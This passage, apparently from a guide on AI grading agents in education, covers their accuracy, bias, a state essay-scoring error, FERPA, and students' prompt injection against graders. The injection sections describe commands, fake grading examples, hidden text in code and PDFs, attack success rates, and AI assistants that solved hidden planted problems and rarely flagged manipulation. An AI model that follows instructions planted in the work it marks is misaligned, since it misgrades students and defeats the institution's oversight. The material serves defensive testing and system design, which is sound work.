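| C | 48 | 50 | Fail | **Pass** |
| D | 49 | 51 | Fail | **Pass** |
| E | 50 | 48 | Pass | **Fail** |
| F | 51 | 49 | Pass | **Fail** |
| G | 52 | 54 | Pass | Pass |
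| H | 60 | 58 | Pass | Pass |
| I | 72 | 70 | Pass | Pass |
| J | 85 | 83 | Pass | Pass |

Four of the ten students get a different pass/fail result from the agent than from the human, even though the agent is always within two marks of the human, the mean score difference is zero and the QWK is 0.99. QWK is high because two marks is small compared with the spread of scores from 35 to 85, but it's enough to change the result for a student close to the pass line. Staff therefore have to count pass/fail disagreements directly. They should count wrong fails and wrong passes separately, because wrong fails harm students and wrong passes harm people who rely on the qualification.

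A second human marker who differed from the first by two marks could change as many results as the agent does. The number of results the agent changes is therefore meaningful only when compared with the number that change between two human markers.

Real classes have fewer students so close to a grade boundary, but even a low error rate can affect many students. If the agent puts 2% of 20,000 grades on the wrong side of a boundary, and each grade belongs to a different student, 400 students get the wrong result. A scale with five letter grades has four boundaries where this can happen.

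### How close models come to human markers

Researchers have worked on automated essay scoring since the 1960s. Corsi and colleagues recount that some early systems matched human marks while rewarding length and sophisticated vocabulary. High agreement therefore didn't prove that a system was scoring essays on the right qualities. General-purpose language models at first agreed less closely with human markers. In a 2023 experiment, a GPT model that had seen no marked examples reached a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK, where 1 is perfect agreement) of only 0.39 on essays from an English test.

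*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the larger recent studies. It used 781 essays by ninth-grade students in Estonia and 764 by twelfth-grade students. The students wrote them in a trial run of electronic national exams in spring 2024, and two assessors marked each essay. The rubric has nine categories worth up to 3 points each, for a total of 27. The researchers gave models from OpenAI and Google the rubric and the essay, with no marked examples, and asked about one category at a time so that the score for one couldn't influence another.

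On the ninth-grade essays, the average gap between a model's total score and the mean of the two assessors' scores ranged from 2.7 points for GPT-4o to 4.2 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The twelfth-grade essays were harder to grade accurately, with Gemini 2.0 Flash off by 3.4 points on average and GPT-4.1 by 5.0. GPT-4.1 was also far too lenient, giving 4.7 points more than the assessors' average of 13.9. Telling it to mark more strictly reduced the excess only to 4.3 points.

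Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models' accuracy was comparable to that of human raters, but their results contradict their other conclusion, that the models' scores always stayed within the human range. Depending on the model, 46% to 68% of ninth-grade totals and 36% to 55% of twelfth-grade totals fell within it. The range can also be wider than the gap between the two assessors' totals, because its lower end adds up the lower of their scores in each category and its upper end adds up the higher.

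The claim of comparable accuracy is harder to judge. In some categories, such as vocabulary, the models' errors were close to the assessors' own. But the study measures error as the distance from the two assessors' average, and each assessor supplied half of that average. If all errors were independent, a model as accurate as one assessor would be about 1.7 times as far from the average as that assessor. This makes the models look less accurate than they are, though it can't explain GPT-4.1's leniency. Comparing the agent with each assessor separately, and the assessors with each other, avoids the problem.

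The researchers want people to keep the final decision. In one arrangement they propose, a human and a model each mark every essay and a human moderator resolves large differences. In another, the model's scores direct assessors to borderline and disputed essays. They leave open how much professional judgement teachers should hand over. Nor did they set out to find the best model, and the ones they used are now old. (They also tried adding instructions to the essays, which is a problem of manipulation rather than accuracy.)

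Corsi and colleagues used newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in March 2026. The best agreement with human marks at each university, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was only moderate: 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. The best single model put 62% of the Cambridge assignments in the same degree class as the human mark, but only 37% of those from Manchester Metropolitan. Supplying the university's full rubric helped none of the three models and made Gemini clearly worse. An institution that expects a detailed rubric to make its agent accurate should test that assumption too.

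All three models marked in too narrow a range. On average, they gave 11.6 marks too many to work that human markers had given less than 50, and 11.9 too few to first-class work. In the UK, where the pass mark for undergraduate work is usually 40, overmarking weak work by that much could turn a clear fail into a pass.

These two figures are probably too high. As Sunkavalli (2026) explains in *LLM Judges as Raters*, some work has a very low human mark partly because the marker was unusually harsh that day, so almost any second opinion would be higher. Sunkavalli dealt with this by using one human rater to sort essays by quality and another to measure the models' errors. The bunching was clear on two of four sets of essays, absent on one and reversed on another. In the UK study, the models' marks were also less spread out than the human marks at every university, so some of the bunching there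 may well be real. Each assignment had only one moderated mark, so the study can't show how often a second human would have disagreed.

Sunkavalli's main finding is that models differ in how harshly they grade. Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays for a national exam on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Their scores correlated about equally well with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below. A buyer who compared only the correlations would miss this difference. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) makes the same point about short answers.

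With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged by their human scores. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate the model's average error and correct for it. This reduced the wrong fails to 10% but raised the wrong passes from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and may not be very reliable. But Sunkavalli also used a set of American essays scored by two trained raters, and took one rater's scores as the standard. By that standard, the typical uncorrected model wrongly failed 66% of all the essays in the set, compared with 4% for the other rater.

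Nova Lite is a cheap model, and newer and more expensive ones may do much better. But a higher price doesn't guarantee better grading, since the harshest of the twelve models was the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models may also be lenient. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (August 2026) reported on a study in which AI gave essays higher marks than humans did.

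### Marking the same work twice

A language model can give the same work different scores on different occasions. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), one of the few studies of an agent rather than a model alone, treats consistency across repeated grading as separate from agreement with human graders. An institution can test consistency cheaply by having the agent mark the same sample several times in separate sessions.

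In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded each of 435 handwritten 40-point exams four times. When the researchers compared any two runs, 67.5% of the totals were identical and 77.2% were within one point. They call this reliability exceptionally high, but it also means that about half the students received at least two different totals across the four runs, which matters for students near a grade boundary.

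Corsi and colleagues got steadier results on essays. They rescored 165 assignments five times with each model, using the setting that makes output least random. Depending on the model, between 87% and 99% of assignments stayed in the same degree class. A vendor's product may use a different setting, and Sunkavalli found that much of the variation between runs came from the choice of setting.

A model that gives an essay 45 five times in a row may still be wrong, and averaging repeated runs doesn't correct an error they share. Repeated runs are more useful for finding doubtful cases. If a student passes on three runs and fails on two, a person should decide the grade.

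Scores can also change when a vendor updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the harshness of the grading changed in all five. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. An institution that switched mid-year would have seen its students' scores drop suddenly even if their writing hadn't changed. It can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of human-marked essays and having each new version score them before it marks anything else. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, while the smallest, of 19 points, needed about 100.

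### Comparing groups of students

An agent's grades can be accurate overall but unfair to a small group. If an agent marks 5% of students four points too low and everyone else correctly, the mean score difference is only 0.2 points.

*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) found such differences by language background. The study used a version of Google's Gemma 3, trained on marked essays, to score 12,100 English-test essays by speakers of 11 first languages. The test's maker had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was European than to those whose first language was East Asian. This is good reason to check for the problem, but with only three bands, some of the gap could reflect real differences in quality within a band, and the study can't show how much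 of it was unfair.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, 2026) tested for bias by changing the style of answers but not their content. The 180 responses covered mathematics, programming and essays, and included versions with grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing. Two models gave the altered essays lower marks, by 0.64 to 4.25 standard deviations, despite instructions to guard against this bias. These effects are large, but they come from a small set of constructed answers. Some loss of marks is also legitimate if the rubric rewards correct language, so institutions have to decide beforehand which differences in style should count.

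The UK study suggests something similar. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length. The human marks were reliably associated with five of these features, and the models' combined marks with 20. A model that relies more on surface features of the writing could disadvantage students who know the subject but write less fluently, although the study didn't compare groups of students.

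Small groups make these comparisons difficult. Suppose the gap between the agent's mark and the human's varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of eight marks. With 30 essays from a group, the institution can estimate the average gap only to within about three marks either way. Narrowing that to one mark takes about 250 essays, more than many colleges could collect from, for example, deaf students or speakers of one language. A finding of no significant difference may therefore mean only that the sample was too small. Jadhav's method is useful because staff can make as many altered versions as they need and can apply it to the assignments the agent will mark.

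It also avoids a second weakness, which is that agreement with human markers can show that the agent is no less fair than they are, but not that it is fair. If the markers unfairly penalize non-native phrasing and the agent does the same, the standardized difference between groups will be close to zero.

Results at the pass line also need to be broken down by group. Even when two groups have the same average gap, the agent can wrongly fail many more students in one group if more of that group's students are close to the line.

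### The Massachusetts scoring error

Even a good test won't catch every fault, as a case in Massachusetts shows. The state uses a computer to score essays on its MCAS school tests. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, people first score thousands of essays, the contractor feeds these into the system, and staff then test it on other essays. In grades 3 to 8, the computer gives the first score and people rescore 10% of the essays. In grade 10, the computer and a person each score every essay. The Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) explains that state officials had been studying automated scoring since at least 2018, partly to get results to schools sooner.

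In 2025 an AI system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 MCAS essays, in 145 districts. The state education department told Boston.com that the cause was a "temporary technical issue" (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). That description could cover many faults, such as the system misjudging a complete essay or receiving one with half its text missing.

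In mid-July, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some students' scores didn't match their essays and told the principal and district leaders. An assistant superintendent looked at three of the essays. Two scores were off by one and two points, but the third essay had received 0 out of 7 and deserved a 6. The department had sent districts preliminary results so that they could report errors like these. The testing contractor, Cognia, rescored the affected essays, and the department considered the matter resolved by early August, before families usually get their full reports.

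Only 0.19% of the scores were wrong. If the 10% of essays that people rescored had been a random sample, it would have included about 140 wrong scores among 75,000, too few to noticeably change average agreement. But someone who knows the student would easily spot a zero for a competent essay. Institutions can imitate the teacher's check by having a person review every zero, and every score far below the student's other work, before releasing results. A test before deployment couldn't have caught a fault that arose later, so checks on live scores have to continue for as long as the agent is marking.

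### Human disagreement and repeated errors

There is strong evidence that human marking is unreliable too, so one could reasonably object to holding an agent to a standard that an institution's own staff don't meet. In older studies of UK psychology degrees and university exams that Corsi and colleagues cite, correlations between two markers of the same work ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. In Estonia's official twelfth-grade exam, a third marker grades an essay when the first two differ by more than 30%. Karjus and colleagues report that this happened with 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Of the 96 students who appealed in 2024, 60% got a higher score, although students probably appeal when they have a strong case.

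Texas schools asked for 64,489 rescores of written answers on the state's reading tests in spring 2026, nearly three times as many as the year before. Human rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which relays figures from The Texas Tribune. Computers had given 58% of the scores that were raised, and people had given 42%. This split doesn't show that computers were less accurate, because they seem to do most of the grading and schools choose which scores to challenge.

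The agent should be required to match a second human marker, not to be perfect. Trained markers can set a high standard. On the American essays that Sunkavalli used, the two raters' average scores differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while those of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%.

But even an agent that matches a human marker on every measure can do a different kind of harm if it marks everyone. Suppose the harshness of markers varies with a standard deviation of four marks. If a student takes 16 courses with 16 different markers, the harsh and lenient marking will partly cancel out, and the student's average will typically shift by about one mark (four divided by the square root of 16). If the same agent marks all 16 courses and is four marks too harsh, the student's average will drop by four marks.

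A repeated error is also harder to notice. If one teaching assistant marks harshly, the other groups in the course provide a comparison, but if an agent marks every group harshly, the cohort just looks weak and students who compare marks see nothing odd.

These problems are not unique to AI. An instructor who marks a whole class alone can be unfair to every student in it, and a faulty answer key can affect a whole state. The Gilmer Mirror (2026), in *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve*, reported that about 27,200 Texas students received extra credit in September 2026 after a manual rescore. The state agency told The Texas Tribune that its automated engine had graded none of those answers. An agent used across a university could make the same error in many courses that now have separate markers.

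With a single marker, students' results depend less on who reads their work, and staff who find a constant error can correct everyone's score at once. When Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 marks to each of Claude's scores, the average error fell from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Most of the error remained because it differed from one assignment to another.

A second mark from another company's model is a limited check on the first, because different models can err in the same way. All three models in the UK study erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments. Corsi and colleagues would have expected 18.8% if the errors had been independent. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human marks. A student who appeals against an agent's mark should therefore get a second mark from a person, preferably one who hasn't seen the agent's mark.

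## Preventing students from manipulating the agent

The grading tests described so far assume that students submit honest work. An agent that passes them may still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a student puts instructions to the model in an essay.

### Why submitted work is untrusted input

A language model receives the university's rubric and the student's essay as one long text, so it can mistake a sentence in the essay demanding full marks for a marking instruction. A human marker wouldn't, because they know which text came from the student. The program around the model can label where the essay starts and ends, but the labels are also text, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow them. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of AI marking in two computer-science exams, cites research showing that models treat all instructions as equally authoritative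 unless developers have trained them to rank some above others. It also cites evidence that models rarely point out when instructions conflict.

The model may read text that no person sees. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes an informal test in which two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, had to write an answer sheet for an algebra quiz. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge, but the PDF also contained a sixth problem that only software could read. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway. This did no harm, but it shows that hidden text can change what an assistant takes its task to be.

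Hidden text has also worked in a real course, though the instructor planted it. A history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi added an instruction in white type to an exam question, telling any AI model that read it to mention Madagascar. The word appeared in the answers of 32 of 35 students, according to 설 (2026), *시험지에 '이 방법'으로 함정 숨겨놨더니⋯AI 쓴 학생 줄줄이 적발*, a Korean news report based on the professor's own account.

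Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, relays the discovery of 17 research papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only a positive review. There seems to be no similar count of how many students try this in their coursework.

The attacks that researchers have tested on AI graders are mostly of three types:

- Commands tell the model to ignore the rubric, or to play the part of a lenient teacher, and give full marks.
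- False grading examples show the model a series of bad answers, each with full marks and a made-up justification. Some grading systems include genuine examples to show the model how strict to be, so it may mistake the false ones for its standard.
- Text hidden in code sits where the computer ignores it, for example in a programmer's comment or in a branch that never runs. The program works as before, but the model reads everything.

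### Two studies with very different results

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important** You should give me full credits!*, found that attacks on AI graders raised the score in 56.9% of attempts on average. They had five models mark 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with and without an attack. Each attack had to work on any question, since students sitting an exam don't know the questions beforehand. Some attacks were commands written by people, others were written by a second AI model that revised them after seeing the scores, and a third type consisted of 32 false grading examples.

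Some models were much easier to manipulate than others. Handwritten commands raised every score given by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, commands and machine-written attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, but false grading examples worked far more often. Machine-written attacks were generally weaker than handwritten ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of feedback, because an attacker can't tell from a score alone why an attempt failed. A student who sees only a mark would have the same difficulty.

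Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, reached a more reassuring conclusion after roughly 40,000 grading trials. Models marked 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers out of 10, using a five-part rubric. The attack was a command, either one sentence or a long paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end of a paper. It raised scores from three frontier models, the most capable available when the researchers planned the study, by only about 2.6 percentage points on average. Scores from GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, rose by nearly 20. Gemini 3 Pro was the least resistant of the three frontier models. The long command raised its scores by more than 10 percentage points when placed at the beginning or middle of a research paper.

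The frontier models mentioned the manipulation attempt in only 1.4% of trials. They mentioned it less often with the long command (0.6%) than with the short one (2.3%), possibly because the long command told them not to, but both rates are very low. If the agent's comments don't mention an attempt, an instructor can't conclude that nobody tried to manipulate it.

### Why the results differ

Li and colleagues counted how often the score rose at all, while Wanjura and colleagues measured the average rise. These measures can give very different impressions of the same attack. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, with a warning against manipulation in place, commands raised GPT-5 mini's scores in 54% of attempts, but the average rise was only about 11% of the scale.

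Counting every rise in score as a successful attack includes ordinary grading noise. Suppose a model changes 20% of its scores when it marks the same answers again, half of them upwards. A harmless sentence added to each answer would then seem to succeed 10% of the time. Li and colleagues marked each answer five times to reduce the effect of chance, but they don't report how often scores rose without an attack. Their success rate of under 10% for commands against Claude may be mostly noise, especially since Claude's average score fell on some sets of questions. But noise can't explain a model that raises every score, and most of the average increases in the study were statistically significant. Counting rises can also understate the success rate, because answers that already have full marks can't score higher.

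The studies also used different models and attacks. Two of the five models in the first study were small models that anyone can download, and the second study didn't test false grading examples. The studies largely agree where they overlap, as Claude models mostly ignored plain commands in both. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's results with false examples show that a model can resist one type of attack and still be vulnerable to another.

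The wording of an attack also affects how well it works. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested attacks on AI reviewers of research papers. With Gemini 3 Flash, the most effective wording almost completely determined the outcome, while weaker versions had much smaller effects. An institution that tests a single command and sees no change therefore learns little about whether a student's differently worded command would work.

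### School essays and programming assignments

In a small injection test within their study of Estonian school essays, Karjus and colleagues added one sentence to each of 100 ninth-grade essays and had GPT-4.1 mark them. The average essay gained 6.4 points out of 27, and every essay gained at least 2. The researchers had not warned the model about manipulation. The model also scored the nine parts of the rubric separately, so the sentence had nine chances to raise each essay's score.

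GPT-4.1 did much better in a system with defences. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) presents a grader for notebooks that mix code, graphs and written analysis, which the researchers used in a machine-learning course with 24 students. The grader marks off the student's text, removes invisible characters, and accepts only scores in a fixed format. In a separate test, the researchers added six types of attack to weak answers to three questions. None raised GPT-4.1's scores, and some may have lowered them by drawing attention to the answer's faults. With the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini, all six raised the score on one of the questions, by an average of one point out of 10.

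The defences may be part of the reason all 18 attacks failed, but Hajizada and colleagues didn't run the same attacks without them. The test was also too small to rule out a true success rate as high as about 17%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for error rates.

Programming assignments seem especially vulnerable. *The Compliance Paradox* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on up to 2,500 student programs each, with instructions hidden in comments, variable names and code that never runs. An attack counted as successful only if it raised the score by more than 15% of the total marks, so noise explains little of the results. The most effective attack, which told the model to play a different role, succeeded on 96% of submissions with DeepSeek-V3.2, 72% with GPT-5 and 30% with GPT-5 mini.

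Sahoo and colleagues argue that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow instructions better, but their own results fit this poorly. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models, had a manipulation rate of 97%, compared with 32% for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

The models in this study saw the code but couldn't run it, whereas many courses first run students' programs through automatic tests. The researchers recommend checking by hand any submission whose test results and model score are far apart, such as a program that fails every test but gets 95 from the model.

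GPT-5 did poorly here, but in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* the GPT-5 models were much more resistant than several others. A model that resists manipulation in one task may not resist it in another. None of these grading experiments included the strongest models available in late 2026, which may do better. Howard's November test is more recent, but it involved answering a quiz rather than grading one.

Institutions therefore have to test their own agent. They can add attacks of each type to past work and compare the scores with those for the same work marked again without an attack. Marking the unaltered work again shows how much of any rise is noise. *students are adversaries red teaming an llm grader*, a blog post by someone who built such a grader, recommends keeping every attack found and rerunning the whole set after each change to the model or the prompt. The post also acknowledges that the grader's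 builder came up with the attacks, and that real students will share what works.

### Warnings and detectors

The simplest defence is a warning in the prompt telling the model to treat the student's work as material to assess, not as instructions. Another is to use a separate model to detect injected instructions before the work reaches the grader. Li and colleagues tested both, and the table shows how often attacks still raised the score.

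| Model | Commands, with warning | Commands, with detector | False examples, with warning | False examples, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3 4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

Warnings are worth including because they add almost no overhead and changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%, but they are clearly not enough on their own. Putting the warning before the student's work may help. In one small model, an early warning cut the model's attention to a command by 55%, compared with about 30% for later warnings, although this measures internal processing, not scores.

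The detector, PIGuard, did much better, but the figures overstate its benefit because they were calculated as if every answer it flagged then received the score it would have had without the attack. In practice, somebody has to remove the injected text or mark the work by hand. The 22% for Gemini is also puzzling, because the detector missed only about 6% of the commands aimed at that model. Random differences between markings may explain some of the gap.

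A detector that catches familiar attacks may miss others. A second detector in the study caught 96% of commands but only 7% of machine-written attacks and 3% of false examples.

Even a good detector flags some honest students. PIGuard's results on commands imply that it flags about 0.4% of honest answers. If 10 of 1,000 submissions contain a command, it will catch about nine and flag about four honest students. Nearly a third of the students it flags will have done nothing wrong. Some may have written an essay about AI security that quotes an attack, or used a template with hidden text that they never saw. A person should therefore review flagged work, and a flag alone shouldn't affect the mark.

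### What write access adds

All these experiments were about getting a better score for one piece of work. Manipulating an agent with write access might do more, because the agent uses the text it has read to decide what to do next. Suppose an agent with an instructor's access token is working through a folder of essays and opens one that contains an instruction to lower a classmate's mark. If the model follows it, its next tool call may name the classmate and a new score, and Canvas will carry out the call because the token allows it.

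The student could also ask for other students' marks, and an agent that can read the gradebook and post comments might include them in its feedback on the essay. This would expose private records without changing any grades, so an institution can't assume that an agent that only writes feedback is harmless.

Such an attack works only if the model follows the student's instruction, the agent has a suitable tool, its access token permits the action, and no other program or person stops it. An institution can't be sure that the model will ignore the instruction, but it controls the other three conditions. Denying the agent access to other students' records is more reliable than relying on the model to ignore every instruction about them in an essay.

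There appears to be no published case or experiment in which a student's work made an agent alter another student's record in an LMS or SIS. The risk is an inference from how agents work and from attacks on other software. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) cites a demonstration that text in retrieved documents can manipulate applications built on language models. In education there are so far only warnings, such as an automated audit by the security company Snyk, published on skills.sh. It rated the bulk-grading instructions for Canvas a medium risk because student submissions could influence what the agent does. The audit examined the instructions but did not carry out an attack.

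The risk applies to the transcripts, medical notes and appeals that students upload, as well as to their essays. An agent in the registrar's office may have access to more important records than a grading agent.

### Persuasion through chat

A student may be able to manipulate an agent by arguing with it, as well as by planting text for it to read. If a college offers a chat agent for questions about grades, a student can claim that an instructor promised an extension, appeal to fairness, or keep rewording the same request. Unlike a submitted essay, a conversation lets the student adjust to each reply.

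There is little research on preventing students from manipulating agents that can change their records. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, tested whether simulated students could get AI tutors to reveal answers, using six groups of persuasive and adversarial techniques. Language models simply told to act as manipulative students often failed, so the researchers trained a model specifically to get tutors to break their rules. They also found that simple defences made tutors give away fewer answers. These results may not carry over to agents with write access, because revealing an answer is different from changing a grade.

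Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025), in *How to Trick Your AI TA*, put persuasive text inside the submission, such as a claim that the program had passed all its tests. Such appeals sometimes worked, but telling the model to act as a lenient marker was more effective overall. With one small model, claiming such evidence lowered the scores.

An institution can avoid much of this problem by giving the chat agent no authority over grades. The agent can still explain a mark and pass a complaint to the instructor. When a decision depends on a fact, an ordinary program should look up the fact, as with payment holds. If a student says the dean has approved a late withdrawal, the program should check for the approval in the system where deans record it, so that the outcome doesn't depend on how convincing the student is.

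### Browser agents under a user's login

Students can use browser agents, which act through the user's own login, to do coursework. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes a demonstration in which an OpenAI agent signed in to Canvas, looked up what was due, completed a quiz and wrote a short piece of work. Mills reports in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* that Perplexity's Comet browser went straight to completing quizzes in a test account. In these cases, the gradebook correctly records a score for work that the student didn't do, without anyone tampering with it.

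An LMS has trouble telling such an agent from its user, because the agent acts through the user's own browser and login. The California Virtual Campus, which coordinates online courses for the state's community colleges, has urged Instructure to develop ways to detect and block agents. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) acknowledges that no single technical solution covers every situation. In *[Account Settings] Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, a Canvas user made the same request and complained that an earlier one had been marked "Will Not Consider".

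Controlling the student's computer works better than detection by the LMS. The University of Missouri System's *AI testing threats and countermeasures* rates an ordinary online Canvas exam as vulnerable to AI agents. According to its table, paper exams defeat the agents, and so does LockDown Browser, in both classroom and online exams, by restricting what else the computer can do. The monitoring service Honorlock also defeats them in online exams if its browser guard is turned on.

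An instructor's browser agent is a greater danger to the records. It reads students' work in a session that can also change their grades and perhaps read the instructor's email. If approving a grade means clicking a button on a web page, the agent can also approve its own grading, because it uses the instructor's login.

A student's browser agent has less access, but it can still do harm. In a hypothetical case, if the student is signed in to the registration system, hidden text on another page might get the agent to drop a course, which could endanger a student visa.

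Institutions can reduce both risks by requiring a second confirmation on another device, such as a phone, before final grades or withdrawals go through. An agent confined to the browser can't give that confirmation. The user still has to read the message on the phone, which should name the course and the change.

### Separating the reader from the writer

The most dependable protection is to make sure that the model reading students' work can't change anything. This is the two-account arrangement applied to marking. Suppose an essay has four criteria, each worth up to 5 points, and deserves 11 out of 20. The system could mark it as follows:

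1. An ordinary program downloads the essay and records which student, course and assignment it belongs to. It removes the student's name and any invisible characters.
2. The program sends the rubric and the essay to a language model that has no tools, no access token and no other student's work. The model returns a number and a short reason for each criterion.
3. Another ordinary program checks that there are exactly four whole numbers from 0 to 5 and adds them up. If there aren't, it sends the essay to a person.
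4. A separate program attaches the total to the student recorded in step 1 and puts it in the queue for approval. Once a person approves it, the program posts it, using an account that can only post scores for this assignment.

The system starts a new session with the model for each essay, so text in one essay can't influence the marking of the next. The table shows what happens if an essay contains malicious instructions and the model tries to follow them.

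| What the hidden text asks for | What happens |
|---|---|
| 50 points on one criterion | The range check fails and a person looks at the essay |
| A lower mark for a classmate | Nothing, because the system takes the student's identity from step 1 |
| A later deadline | Nothing, because the model has no tool for changing it |
| The access token | Nothing, because the model never receives it |
| Full marks on all four criteria | The essay gets 20 instead of 11 unless a person notices |

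Hajizada and colleagues' system resembles this design in several ways. Its model returns scores in a fixed format, the program forces them into the permitted range, and an instructor reviews them before release. However, forcing scores into range turns 50 out of 5 into 5 out of 5, which gives the attacker full marks and hides a sign that something went wrong. Rejecting an out-of-range score and alerting a person is safer.

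The reasons that the model writes are free text, so they can carry hidden instructions. If a second AI model reads them, perhaps to summarize feedback for the instructor, it could follow an instruction that the first model copied from the essay. If the reasons appear on a web page, the program has to display them as plain text so that a browser can't run them as code. Failing to do this is the kind of flaw that let an attacker into Canvas in 2026.

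This design makes the agent less flexible, because the model can't open a link in the essay, fetch a missing appendix or run a student's program. Ordinary software has to do these things beforehand, and run any student code on an isolated machine with no access to the network or to records. This matters little for most essays, but it may be a nuisance for projects with many files.

### What the design can't prevent

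Range checks can't detect a false score that falls within the permitted range. The notebook grader's checks accepted GPT-4.1 mini's inflated marks because they were valid numbers. Breaking the rubric into yes-or-no questions and having a program add up the points stops a student from inventing a score of 200%, but the model can still answer yes to every question.

Overall statistics are unlikely to reveal such cases. If three students in a course of 500 each gain 30 marks, the course average rises by only 0.18. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rated the attacks in *GradingAttack* partly on how little they changed the grader's overall accuracy. Random checks may miss the students too. If a person marks a random 10% of the essays, the chance of including at least one of the three is only about 27%.

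Targeted checks should find more manipulation. A program can compare the text it extracts from a file with the text visible on the page, and send any file where the two differ to a person. This would expose white type and invisible layers in a PDF, but not a command in ordinary type or a comment in submitted code, so reviewers also need to see the full text that the model received. A reviewer who checks only the printed page could approve an inflated mark without seeing the sentence that caused it.

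## Complying with US student privacy law

Keeping an agent away from other students' records also helps an institution comply with US privacy law, which restricts who may see a student's records and how they may use them. The main federal statute is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974. Congress wrote FERPA with paper files in mind, and neither the act nor its regulations mention AI. Institutions therefore have to apply old definitions to agents, and on several points no court or regulator has explained how.

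### Who and what FERPA covers

FERPA applies to schools, school districts, colleges and universities that receive money under a program run by the US Department of Education. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, this includes tuition that students pay with federal grants or loans. If a university receives any such money, FERPA applies to all its departments. Parents hold FERPA rights until the student turns 18 or enrols in college, when the rights pass to the student.

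A record in any form, including handwriting, video and computer files, is an education record if it directly relates to a student and is maintained by the institution or a party acting for it. The regulations exclude notes that a teacher keeps as a personal memory aid and shows to nobody except a temporary substitute. They also exclude grades that classmates give each other's papers, until the teacher collects and records them.

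That last exclusion follows *Owasso v. Falvo*, a 2002 case in which the Supreme Court declined to decide whether FERPA protects a teacher's gradebook. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)*, updated in June 2026, the Education Department and a few lower courts appear to have concluded that FERPA does protect it, so an institution would be unwise to assume otherwise.

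An institution needs signed and dated consent before it discloses identifiable information from an education record, and the consent must name the records, the purpose and the recipient. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) and Its Exceptions* (2026) lists the many exceptions, including those for financial aid, subpoenas and emergencies. Collecting a signature from every student before an agent can mark essays is rarely practical, so vendors usually rely on the exception for "school officials".

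The regulations define disclosure as giving access to a "party", meaning an individual, agency, institution or organization. A language model is none of these, so the legal question is which companies receive the records. If a university runs a model on its own computers, possibly no outside party receives the records, in which case only the rules on internal access apply. If an instructor connects a personal chatbot account to Canvas, the chatbot's maker receives student records without an agreement with the university. In *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, Sparks (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified in August 2026 that teachers might violate FERPA if they uploaded student work to its Claude for Teachers program without their district's approval.

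Student information with the names removed is still identifiable if it would let a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of the circumstances, work out who the student is. Canvas MCP can replace names with pseudonyms, but an essay about a local accident may still identify its writer. Sparks describes a hypothetical case in which an AI tool combines an essay about a family fight on holiday with another teacher's request for a letter to a child whose parents are divorcing. Sparks found no research on re-identification that used student data.

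### The school official exception

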